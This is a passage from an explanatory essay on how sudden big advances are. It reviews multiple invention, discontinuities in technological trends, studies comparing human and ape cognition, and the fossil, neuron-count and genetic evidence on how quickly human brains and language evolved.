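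Famous inventions seem to be duplicated more often. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* examined about 190 important inventions made between 1800 and 1970. For 105 of them (55%), someone else had at least described a workable version or made a serious attempt, and 72 (38%) had more than one success or near-success. In the Poisson model, 38% corresponds to an average of about 0.9 finders. Potter had to make many judgement calls about which attempts were independent, but it makes sense that important problems attract more people. Clancy reports that the most popular group of proteins in the structural biology data had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

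This affects what would have happened if a particular scientist had never lived. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2–3% a year, then more likely than not, nobody will publish it within twenty years. At 10% a year, which Clancy suggests as an illustration for important work, the chance that nobody publishes it in that time falls to 12%. The ideas most likely to be delayed are those whose importance nobody sees beforehand. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. As the Cold War ended, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

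The model also weakens Merton's argument. If potential discoveries average one finder each, 58% of those that get made will have a single finder by chance alone. So a lone discoverer isn't evidence that the work needed a unique genius, and doesn't need a special explanation.

However, the model includes only the number of people who make a discovery, not their ability. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, but both were extraordinary mathematicians, so their example is no evidence that an average mathematician could have done the same. Also, some discoveries that look simultaneous weren't independent. David Hilbert, a leading mathematician of the time, submitted a theory very close to general relativity five days before Einstein presented his final equations, but he had heard Einstein lecture on the subject that summer and was building on his ideas.

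### Leaps in the history of technology

Technology is easier to measure than theory. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015–2020) looked for discontinuities in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new value of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

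They found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, including 39 of at least a hundred. Many of these came from patchy data where the earlier trend was unclear. Ten events produced a jump of more than a century that stood out clearly from the trend.

| Event | What jumped | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
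| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | about 350 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by an object | 227 |
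| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature for superconduction | 140 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |

When a jump is measured in years of progress on the earlier trend, the figure can be large because the jump was big or because the trend was nearly flat. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, because builders had barely beaten the pyramids in the previous four thousand years. The figure also depends on the curve fitted to the old data. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any before it, was 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend. But the size of warships had been growing at an increasing rate, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

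Only a few of the ten depended on a new scientific idea. Nuclear weapons did, but they also needed a chain reaction with a threshold, like Fermi's, and a project that cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Chemical explosives had become about four times as powerful per weight over a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were more than 2,000 times as powerful per weight as the chemical explosives of the time. The superconductor came from a family of materials that physicists had discovered only the year before, and that worked at temperatures the accepted theory seemed to rule out.

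Several other jumps occurred when a steadily improving technology first became able to do the task being measured. Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains the transatlantic flight this way. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour. With enough range to cross the ocean, it would have been just six years ahead of the trend in ships. Planes kept getting faster, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could fly far enough. Some of the ten leaps were in things that people didn't much need. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and the first telegraph cable was so slow that a ship would have delivered a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner.

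Some celebrated inventions produced no clear jump. US deaths from syphilis did not drop abruptly because of penicillin, partly because an effective but very unpleasant drug already existed. The printing press mainly changed the growth rate of book production. The number of books produced had been doubling every 104 years, and afterwards it doubled every 43. Grace noticed that discontinuities and changes of pace often go together. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a leap often starts a period of faster progress, as one would expect from a cascade.

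On average, 14% of the progress in a trend came from large, clear jumps. The other 86% came in smaller steps or in jumps that the researchers couldn't confirm from the data. That favours Hanson, especially because the researchers had chosen trends that looked likely to contain leaps.

### How common are leaps?

The researchers found at least one large and clear discontinuity in 32% of their trends, but because of how they chose those trends, this figure is a rough upper limit for technology in general. AI Impacts has elsewhere called the base rate "extremely low", although Grace wrote after the full survey that large jumps were more common than she had thought.

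The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with leaps in mind, read about each, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity and 13 more might have. He rated 12 of the 50 (24%) as big discontinuities. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, and he rounded this to 10%. A researcher from the AI Impacts survey replied that the group had already studied seven of the technologies Sempere rated as plausibly big, and that three had passed. This would raise the estimate slightly. But the researcher added that some of Sempere's entries, such as robotics, cover many separate technologies, so the rate for any single one should be lower.

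Part of the disagreement is over whether to measure leaps per year or per century. AI Impacts and Sempere both put the rate of leaps at about 0.1% per year for a given trend or technology. That is extremely low for a single year, but it adds up to nearly 10% over a century.

Another commenter objected to the whole exercise, arguing that almost any development will look continuous to someone who digs enough in archives, and that what matters is whether it was sudden for the people it affected. The commenter's example was large ships, which may have improved smoothly in Europe but appeared suddenly to the Aztecs. Sempere answered that his ratings had not dismissed leaps in this way. He had counted radar as a discontinuity even though it went through several versions during the Second World War, each somewhat better than the last. Those improvements came so fast that German submarines became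 much less effective once the Allies deployed radar.

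## How do human minds differ from those of other animals?

Nobody could chart trends like these for the technology of another species. Chimpanzees have the largest tool kit of any nonhuman animal, with about 20 types of tool, but a human child has a larger one by the age of five. Psychologists disagree about which mental differences explain this. Their answers matter for the argument from the two gaps, which depends on the assumption that a small change in the brain brought a very large gain.

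Two of the main accounts propose a difference of kind. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that only humans can compare one relation with another, as in an analogy. Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues argue in *Symbols and mental programs* that only humans combine mental symbols into something like short computer programs. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that the underlying difference is one of degree, because human brains can store and pass on more information in a given time. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, find no single trait that explains the gap, and think that humans are unusual in how their abilities strengthen one another.

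Both sides claim Darwin's support. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon says Darwin was right about differences of degree, but that these lead to differences in kind. Although Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) titled their paper "Darwin's Mistake", they concluded in a reply to their critics that their hypothesis was closer to Darwin's views than to those of many of their contemporaries.

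### The same tests for apes and toddlers

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on the same 16 tasks. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and a care centre in Indonesia. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a reward while the experimenter moved the cups that hid it. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or using a person's gestures to find food.

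The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% of the physical trials right, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% and both species of ape 33–36%. The chimpanzees beat the children at adding up amounts and at raking in a reward with a stick. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led in both areas. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special social skills, which appear early and let children learn everything else from the people around them.

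However, this tie on the physical tasks is weak evidence about adults. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental growth ahead of them. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite the view that an ape can do anything a child can until the child is about three, and they attribute children's later advantage to growing information capacity. If they are right, the children, at two and a half, were too young to show a general human advantage.

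The social tasks may also have favoured the children, who had a parent with them and dealt with a member of their own species. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses a test in which a person points to the box that hides food. Captive chimpanzees usually do badly at this, but chimpanzees and bonobos raised in human surroundings understand pointing. Moore therefore thinks the others fail because they aren't paying attention to the person. They look for clues around the boxes and guess if they find none.

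Moore favours Kliesch's explanation, which traces this habit to infancy. Young chimpanzees can move around on their own at three to five months, but human babies can't until eight to twelve months. For several months, babies are curious about things they can't reach, so they learn to watch the faces of people who can. On this account, much of the social difference comes from what infants attend to and doesn't require a new mental ability. But this explanation can't easily account for all of Herrmann's results, because the apes tested had also grown up in close contact with human carers.

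Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye reported in 2025 that bonobos can take account of what a person doesn't know. A person sat opposite a bonobo and sometimes saw which cup someone hid a treat under. The bonobos pointed to the right cup sooner and more often when the person had not seen where the treat was hidden. Only three bonobos took part, and all were used to working with people, so the result shows that some apes can do this but doesn't show whether apes usually do.

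### Relations between relations

Penn and colleagues think that other animals notice relations they can perceive, such as one object being larger than another, but can't compare relations by the roles that things play in them. Preschool children, by contrast, understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a bird looks nothing like a dog. Penn and colleagues also think that only humans reason about causes nobody can see, such as gravity or another person's beliefs. In their view, language and culture alone can't explain these differences.

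Some animals' test results seem to contradict this. In a relational matching test, an animal that sees the pair AA should choose BB over CD, and one that sees EF should choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans, baboons and pigeons have all passed some version of it. But Penn and colleagues point out that an animal could pass without any concept of sameness, by choosing the display that looks about as varied as the one it was shown.

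Researchers can test this explanation by measuring variety as entropy, in bits. A display of identical icons has an entropy of 0 bits however many there are. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of log₂ 16 = 4 bits, while two different icons have only 1 bit, which is harder to tell from 0. An animal that relies on variety should therefore do well with 16 icons. With two, it should get worse at recognising "different" but not at recognising "same".

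Joël Fagot and colleagues found this pattern in 2001. Two baboons and two people learned to match displays of 16 icons. When the experimenters cut the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons did no better than chance when the two icons were different, but as well as before when they were the same.

It was a clever test, but two baboons are little evidence about chimpanzees, let alone all animals. Penn and colleagues nevertheless write that there is "compelling evidence of an absence" of such reasoning outside humans. Wasserman (2008) replied in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* that animals may lack experiences that relational thought requires, and might develop it if given them. Cantlon and Piantadosi add that children under five often fail such tests too. Both young children and chimpanzees do better after they learn a symbol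 for "same", which suggests that chimpanzees have at least some capacity for these comparisons.

Experiments on causal understanding give more support to Penn and colleagues. In the trap-tube task, an animal must push food out of a tube without letting it fall into a hole. Chimpanzees and some crows learn to do this. But according to Laland and Seed, most fail when the experimenter changes the apparatus so that the animal has to understand what the trap does, while preschool children usually succeed. Even human adults, though, often understand simple tools poorly.

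A 2025 study in *Science* by Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues narrowed the apparent gap between humans and chimpanzees in reasoning about evidence. Chimpanzees saw or heard a clue about which of two containers held food, chose one, and then got a clue favouring the other. They tended to switch if the new clue was stronger and to stay if it was weaker. In another test, a clue lost its influence once the chimpanzees learned that something other than food had produced it. This goes beyond matching displays by eye, but the reasoning was still about food in containers, and nobody has shown that chimpanzees can do the same with abstract ideas.

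### Squares, zig-zags and mental programs

People can usually remember a sequence of only five or six locations. Dehaene and colleagues showed people sequences of eight, in which each point of an octagon lit up once. When the order was irregular, people made mistakes more than half the time. They did much better when the points traced a zig-zag or two squares. Preschool children and Amazonian villagers with little or no schooling also benefited from these patterns.

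Dehaene and colleagues propose that people compress the sequence. They can remember a zig-zag as one short rule instead of eight separate points: jump to the mirror-image point, move the starting point one place along, and do this four times. Two squares are a quarter turn repeated four times, with the whole thing done twice. Such rules are mental programs, and one program can contain another. The length of the shortest program for a sequence predicted how hard people found it to remember.

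To see if other primates do this, the researchers trained 20 baboons to touch the odd one out of six pictures on a screen, such as an apple among slices of watermelon. Then they showed the baboons six four-sided shapes, one of which had a corner out of place. People found the odd shape much more easily when the other five were squares or rectangles than when they were irregular. The baboons did no better with regular shapes, even after long training.

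Schooling and living among rectangular buildings might explain why the people found regular shapes easier, so the researchers also tested French preschoolers and unschooled Himba adults in Namibia. Both groups found regular shapes easier too, but their results differed from those of educated adults. A model that lists properties such as right angles and parallel sides accounted for the educated adults' results, and an image-recognition network accounted for the baboons'. For the preschoolers and the Himba, a mixture of the two worked best. So all these groups of humans differed from the baboons, but education seems to have widened the difference.

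When the baboon results came out, the primatologist Frans de Waal told The New York Times that any claim about human uniqueness would have to wait for tests on apes. Another challenge to such claims came in 2025, when Philipp Schmidbauer, Andreas Nieder and a colleague reported that two carrion crows, trained on a similar task, did find the odd shape more easily among regular shapes. The ancestors of crows and humans separated more than 300 million years ago, far earlier than those of baboons and humans. The crows may have noticed symmetry by eye, without using a mental program. If so, an advantage with regular shapes isn't by itself good evidence that humans use a mental program.

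Monkeys and humans differ more clearly in how they memorise sequences. Monkeys could not memorise a sequence of eight points on the octagon, and needed thousands of trials to learn to repeat four. Humans of all ages found four points easiest when these were next to each other around the octagon. The monkeys did not benefit from this or any other pattern.

### Why four items can differ in kind from three

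Cantlon and Piantadosi propose that memory explains much of this. Their example is the pattern ABAB, which requires holding four items in memory to recognise. After ABA, only A has repeated, and the next letter could be anything. The fourth item shows that the pair AB has occurred twice. If an animal that could hold only three items gained room for a fourth, it could recognise the pattern and learn the rule "repeat AB", which also covers ABABAB and every longer version.

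They tested the idea with a computer model that looks for the shortest program to produce a sequence. The program for ABBABBABB is "repeat ABB three times". For very short sequences, no program is shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner can only memorise them. The model began to find programs shorter than the data once it could hold more than four or five items. Many other structures need at least four items. An analogy has four terms, and a nested pattern such as AABB, in which one AB pair sits inside another, looks the same as a plain AB if there are only two items.

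Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite a theorem about computers. If a computer's memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*), where *n* is the length of the input, it can recognise only "regular" patterns, which need a fixed number of memory states. To check, for example, whether a string consists of some number of As followed by equally many Bs, it needs enough extra memory to keep count.

The theorem proves that more memory can produce a difference in kind, but it doesn't prove that such a difference separates humans from chimpanzees. It applies to memory that grows with the input, which neither species has. People, for example, lose track of a sentence after about two levels of nesting, as in "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed."

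Comparisons between species do show large differences in learning and memory.

| Task | Other animals | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to pick the odd one out of three objects (90% correct) | Monkeys 3,508 trials, chimpanzees 2,208 | Children aged 3–5: 203 trials; aged 6: 96 |
| Learn to tell sequences apart (90% correct) | Macaques 400 trials | 30 trials |
| Repeat a series of locations (better than chance) | Baboons: 3 or 4 locations | Up to 6 locations |

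Humans have some advantages in such tests that have little to do with memory capacity. They know what a test is, and adults can silently name what they see. This could explain part of the difference in learning speed, but is less likely to explain the difference with locations, which are hard to put into words.

In one language-training project, a child and a bonobo both learned to use a keyboard of symbols from the age of three months. During nine months of testing, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.9 units of meaning to 3.2, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. But the bonobo understood far more than it produced. It could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water". It had trouble with sentences that named two things to fetch, such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", even though their grammar was simple.

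Evidence on nested sequences also gives some support to the view that human and animal minds differ in degree. In one study, adults from the United States and the Amazon, American children and macaques learned to touch symbols in an order that people could interpret as nested, like brackets inside brackets. The humans tended to apply the nested order to new combinations. The macaques did so only after extra training, and crows later did at least as well as macaques. Children with more working memory were more likely to use the nested order.

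Dehaene's monkeys are harder for Cantlon and Piantadosi to explain, since the monkeys could repeat four locations but still ignored the pattern. If remembering four locations were enough to use the pattern, the monkeys should have used it. Perhaps holding four items took all their capacity and left none for comparing the items. Chimpanzees with a larger memory would be a better test, and one chimpanzee is famous for his memory.

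### Ayumu and the numerals

Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa taught Ayumu, a chimpanzee at Kyoto University in Japan, the order of the numerals from 1 to 9. In their 2007 experiment, five numerals appeared at random places on a touchscreen before white squares covered them, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. When the numerals stayed on screen for about two-thirds of a second, he and a group of university students both succeeded about 80% of the time. When the researchers cut the time to 0.21 seconds, the students dropped to about 40% while Ayumu stayed near 80%, according to Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*.

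The students had not practised the task, which weakens the conclusion in news reports that chimpanzees have better memories than people. The chimpanzees had trained for a year, in four sessions a week of 50 trials each, or about 10,000 trials in total. When two people practised the task in a later experiment, they matched Ayumu's accuracy. Laland and Seed report that in other experiments, students with training equivalent to his "substantially outperform" him. Ayumu may also have been unusual for a chimpanzee. His mother, Ai, did worse than the students, according to National Geographic's *Chimps trump university students at memory task*.

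In the corrected result, chimpanzees did about as well as people with five numerals, and got 65% right with six, against 80% for people. If they can hold five items in working memory, a limit of three can't explain why they lack grammar and analogy. Collins's *Humans 1, Chimps 0* discusses a possible answer from Dwight Read and colleagues, who put chimpanzees' working memory at two items, give or take one, and doubt that the numeral task measures it. For example, Ayumu might have read the order off a fading image of the screen rather than holding five items in mind and comparing them. The memory account depends heavily on this distinction, and needs a test that measures how many items a chimpanzee can relate to each other.

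### A combination of shared abilities

Laland and Seed argue that attempts to explain the difference by a single uniquely human ability have a poor record, because researchers keep finding supposedly unique abilities in other animals. Western scrub-jays store extra food in a room where they expect no breakfast the next day. A crow bent wire into a hook to get food, and children don't reliably work out how to do this for themselves until they are eight or nine. Other animals can match humans at particular skills, but none outperforms them across many areas.

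On this view, human abilities became exceptional by improving each other. Children start using tools in distinctively human ways only after they begin to talk, perhaps because language helps them combine what they know about objects and actions. Children who understand what other people intend also learn language more easily. Laland and Seed think this feedback works within a childhood, over generations of culture and over evolutionary time. As with Fermi's reactor, whether a small initial advantage would die out or keep growing depends on the strength of the feedback, which nobody has measured.

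The account is hard to test because almost any new finding about animals is compatible with it. The account is also compatible with Cantlon and Piantadosi's, since more memory could strengthen the links between abilities. Laland and Seed acknowledge that apes may do worse on a task because of the ability being tested, or because of attention, self-control, eyesight, dexterity or motivation. They urge researchers to test these alternatives.

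One ability that may still be unique to humans is imagining several versions of events. In one experiment, a reward could fall out of either of two exits. Children of three or four learned to put a hand under both, but apes did not. A 2026 study in *Science* by Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye makes the difference look smaller. They pretended to pour juice into two empty cups in front of Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with symbols, then pretended to empty one. When they asked him where the juice was, he chose the cup that was still supposedly full about two-thirds of the time, compared with the half expected from guessing. He usually chose real juice over pretend juice when offered both, which suggests he didn't confuse the two. But Kanzi was only one animal and had spent his life around humans, so the result may not apply to other apes.

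Researchers have also generalised too readily from a few humans. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that exact concepts of number depend on tools such as number words, so they are found only in humans, though not in all of them. Researchers had long assumed that everyone has them. Chimpanzees vary too, and their tolerance of each other at meals differs more between groups than researchers had thought it differed between species.

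Apes raised by humans do better on many tests than other apes, so part of the measured gap comes from upbringing. But they fall far short of people raised in similar surroundings. The bonobo with the symbol keyboard had training like the child's from the age of three months, and the child was soon far ahead in producing language. Differences that evolved after the two lineages separated must explain at least part of that gap.

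## How suddenly did human abilities evolve?

Those differences have had a long time to build up. *The prefrontal cortex* (Levy, 2023) puts the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages at seven to twelve million years ago, while many geneticists prefer six or seven. For more than half of the time since then, hominins, the species on the human side of the split, had brains about as big as a chimpanzee's. The volumes below come from the compilation in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023).

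| Species | Roughly when it lived | Average brain volume | Skulls measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million years ago | 360–370 ml | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3 million years ago | 446 ml | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2–1.5 million years ago | 609 ml | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (East Africa) | 2–1.5 million years ago | 825 ml | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million–110,000 years ago | 959 ml | 15 |
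| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 years ago | 1,227 ml | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000–40,000 years ago | 1,415 ml | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | 50,000–12,000 years ago | 1,499 ml | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | | 1,330 ml | over 500 |
| Chimpanzees, today | | 405 ml | |

Average brain volume more than tripled in the roughly 3.4 million years between *Australopithecus afarensis* and the people of the late Ice Age. That is about one doubling every two million years, or less than a hundredth of a millilitre per generation. Not every lineage followed this trend. *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall hominin that made stone tools on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of about 430 ml.

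### Slopes or steps?

An average like this could hide sudden jumps. Some researchers think selection favoured slightly larger brains generation after generation. Others think brain size barely changed during the life of a species and rose in short bursts when new species formed, a pattern biologists call punctuated equilibrium.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, used 285 fossil specimens to separate changes in brain size within species from differences between species. Within a species, later individuals tended to have larger brains than earlier ones. After allowing for body size and ancestry, they found no further tendency for later species to have larger brains than earlier species. Brain size increased faster within more recent species, and fastest in Neanderthals. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019),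 in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, had already found such an acceleration when they compared whole species.

184 of the 285 specimens had no body weight estimate, so Püschel and colleagues drew weights at random from a plausible range. They did the same for uncertain dates and species names, and repeated the analysis on 1,000 such datasets.

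Tattersall and colleagues instead interpret the fossils as showing that most increases in brain size came with new species. They see no consistent growth in East Africa between about two million and 900,000 years ago, then a clear rise with *Homo heidelbergensis*. They grant that brains in Java grew from about 917 ml to 1,148 ml over roughly a million years, unless the latest of those skulls belong to a separate species.

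Much of this disagreement is about how to classify fossils into species. If one name covers several species, jumps in brain size between them will look like gradual growth within one. Püschel and colleagues got the same result under other classifications, but several of those merged species, whereas Tattersall thinks that researchers already recognise too few. The choice of classification matters less for whether there was a leap. Brain size rose by about 50% from *Homo ergaster* to *Homo heidelbergensis*, and some 900,000 years separate the two groups of skulls. Even if the whole increase happened in one burst, it would be far from a tripling.

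Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2023), in *The ten-million-year explosion*, report a punctuated rise in the general mental ability of primates, with the largest increase after the split from gorillas. But they inferred the ability of extinct species from brain volume, so their result isn't independent evidence that ability jumped.

### A large primate brain

Volume is a crude measure, because the same volume of brain tissue can hold many small neurons or a few large ones. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a way to count neurons. Her team dissolves brain tissue into a uniform liquid in which the cell nuclei float, stains the nuclei that belong to neurons, and counts them in small samples.

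The counts showed that when one primate brain has ten times as many neurons as another, it weighs about 13 times as much. In other mammals it weighs about 20 times as much, because the neurons also get bigger. The formulas in Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, give about 80 billion neurons for a primate brain of 1,500 grams and fewer than 30 billion for a typical non-primate brain of that weight.

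The usual figure for humans is 86 billion neurons, close to what the primate rule predicts. The human brain also divides its neurons between its main parts much as other primate brains do. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* therefore concludes that it is "not extraordinary within primates" except in its total number of neurons. *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 28 billion neurons for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas. However, Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, finds that the evidence is consistent with anything from 61 to 99 billion neurons for humans, which would be about 2.2 to 3.5 times the chimpanzee estimate.

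Cell counts don't measure how cells connect, so a brain can follow the primate rule for cell numbers and still be wired differently. Levy argues that the human brain grew especially at the front, and links this growth to a larger working memory and more abstract thought.

### Elephants, whales and crows

Elephants are less intelligent than people, even though they have more neurons. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of one African elephant, three times the human figure. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of reasoning and planning, had 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in humans.

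Herculano-Houzel and colleagues took this as support for the view that mental ability depends on the number of neurons in the cortex. But Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that the number in the cortex and cerebellum together was the best guide, and by that measure the elephant would rank far above humans. The narrower hypothesis may be right, but the elephant data can't count as a successful test of it.

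Pilot whales are a better test. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) estimates that ten pilot whales had an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. This is about twice the human number by the same method, counting cells in thin slices under a microscope and scaling up. The paper concludes that the number of neurons in the cortex does not explain human abilities.

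Herculano-Houzel's group disputes the count. An earlier team had estimated from slices that the minke whale's cortex has 12.8 billion neurons. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues dissolved half the brain of one minke whale and estimated 3.2 billion for the whole cortex. They attribute the difference to sparse sampling, because the earlier team had counted at most 215 neurons per brain. Herculano-Houzel's group had predicted only about 3 billion for pilot whales.

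That explanation is incomplete. Sparse sampling makes estimates noisy, but it doesn't obviously make every estimate too high, and the estimates for the ten pilot whales ranged only from 29 to 46 billion neurons. Nobody seems to have counted a pilot whale's neurons by the newer method, so the best-known challenge to the hypothesis remains unresolved.

Neuron counts may help rank species within a group, but a single scale for birds and mammals doesn't work well. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found about 1.2 billion neurons in the part of a raven's brain that corresponds to the cortex, although the whole brain weighs only 14 grams. Crows have many more neurons there than ostriches, whose brains are larger. Gorillas and orangutans have around eight billion in the cortex, yet in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, eight hand-raised ravens did about as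 well as apes on most parts of a test battery like the one that Herrmann and colleagues gave to chimpanzees and toddlers.

### Many genes, some with large effects

In principle, a small genetic change could greatly enlarge the brain. Neurons come from progenitor cells, which first multiply by dividing. If each progenitor divided once more before producing neurons, the number of neurons would double. A threefold difference between humans and chimpanzees corresponds to about 1.6 extra rounds of division.

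Geneticists have found several changes that act on this process. The gene *ARHGAP11B* arose after the split from chimpanzees as a partial copy of an older gene, and a later change to a single DNA letter gave it a new function. When researchers put it into marmoset fetuses, the cortex grew larger and began to fold. Extra copies of another gene, *NOTCH2NL*, appeared about three or four million years ago and keep progenitors multiplying for longer. In 2025 Debra Silver and colleagues reported that the human version of HARE5, a stretch of DNA that controls a nearby gene, enlarged the cortex of mice by about 6.5%. Four small mutations made the human version more active.

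*The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* proposes a more gradual process. DUF1220 is a short protein segment that the genome encodes many times, and humans have about twice as many copies as chimpanzees. Each added copy might have enlarged the brain a little. The evidence is mostly that copy number and brain size rise together across primates, which doesn't show that one causes the other.

Nobody knows how many mutations mattered for human abilities. The candidates include thousands of regions of DNA that hardly changed in other animals but changed quickly in humans. Modern humans differ much less from Neanderthals. Nearly all living people share around a hundred protein changes that Neanderthals lacked. The genes identified so far arose at different times over several million years. So individual mutations may have had large effects, but no single mutation produced the human brain.

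### Did one mutation produce language?

The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick argue that language is an exception. In *Why Only Us* (2016), they reduce its core to one operation, Merge, which combines two items into a unit that can itself be combined again. Merging "the" with "book" gives "the book", merging that with "read" gives "read the book", and this can continue without limit. They propose that a small rewiring of the brain, perhaps from a single mutation, gave Merge to one person in Africa, whose descendants spread it.

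The first person with Merge would have had nobody to talk to. Chomsky answers that Merge was useful for thinking before anyone used it to communicate. Reboul (2015), in *Why language really is not a communication system*, defends a similar order of events, but thinks the change required a profound reorganisation of the brain's connections.

Bart de Boer and colleagues worked out the population genetics in 2020. Most new mutations, even useful ones, disappear by chance. If a mutation gives its carriers a reproductive advantage of *s*, its chance of spreading to the whole population is about 2*s* when *s* is small. A 1% advantage gives it about a 2% chance, and in a population of 15,000 the spread takes roughly 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years. With a 10% advantage, the chance is nearly 20% and the spread takes about 5,000 years. A mutation with a huge benefit could therefore have spread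 in the time available.

However, highly beneficial mutations are very rare. For example, if the advantages of useful mutations averaged 1% and followed an exponential distribution, advantages of 10% or more would be about 8,000 times rarer than advantages of 1% or more, but only about ten times as likely to spread. De Boer and colleagues concluded that a moderate number of mutations with moderate effects is the most likely route.

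This calculation assumes that intermediate steps were possible and useful. Berwick and Chomsky deny this because they think there is no such thing as half of Merge. Pedro Tiago Martins and Cedric Boeckx replied that an operation can be simple to define and still need several biological changes. For example, the ability to combine two separate items might have evolved before the ability to move an item within a sentence. The genetics doesn't show whether Merge is divisible, but it removes one reason for thinking language must have come from a single mutation.

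The history of *FOXP2* is a reason for caution about genes proposed to explain human abilities. Damage to the gene impairs speech, and in 2002 geneticists reported signs that the human version had spread within the last 200,000 years. Neanderthals later turned out to share its two distinctive protein changes, and a larger study in 2018 found no sign of a recent spread.

Language could also have appeared suddenly without a new mutation. Tattersall thinks that the brain needed for language came with *Homo sapiens*, at least 230,000 years ago, but that people invented language only around 100,000 years ago. Similarly, the ancestors of birds had feathers before they flew.

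### The revolution that wasn't

Speech leaves no fossils, so researchers estimate when language began from the objects people made. In the late twentieth century, many archaeologists believed that modern behaviour began abruptly about 50,000 years ago. In Europe, cave art, ornaments and finely made bone tools appear within a few thousand years of each other. Richard Klein of Stanford University suggested that a genetic change affecting the brain was responsible.

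Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued against this idea in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000). They pointed out that the change looks abrupt in Europe because *Homo sapiens* arrived there with its skills already developed. In Africa, the same skills appear at different places and times. People made long stone blades more than 250,000 years ago and barbed bone points about 90,000 years ago. Later finds fit this pattern, including shell beads from Morocco more than 140,000 years old and engraved ochre from South Africa about 75,000 years old. Some of these practices also disappeared for thousands of years and then came back, which a permanent change in the brain would not explain.

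Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make stone tools from sites spanning 3.3 million years. Until about 1.8 million years ago, the sequences had two to four steps, and over the next 1.2 million years they reached seven. Apes, untrained people and random stone-breaking can produce sequences of up to six steps. After about 600,000 years ago, some sequences had as many as 18. Younger sites are more numerous and better preserved, which makes rare complex tools easier to find, but the rise is large and coincides with the larger brains of *Homo heidelbergensis*.

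The speed of change therefore depends heavily on the measure.

| Measure | Change | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | Tripled | About 3.4 million years |
| Longest sequence for making a stone tool | From 7 steps to 18 | Less than 600,000 years |
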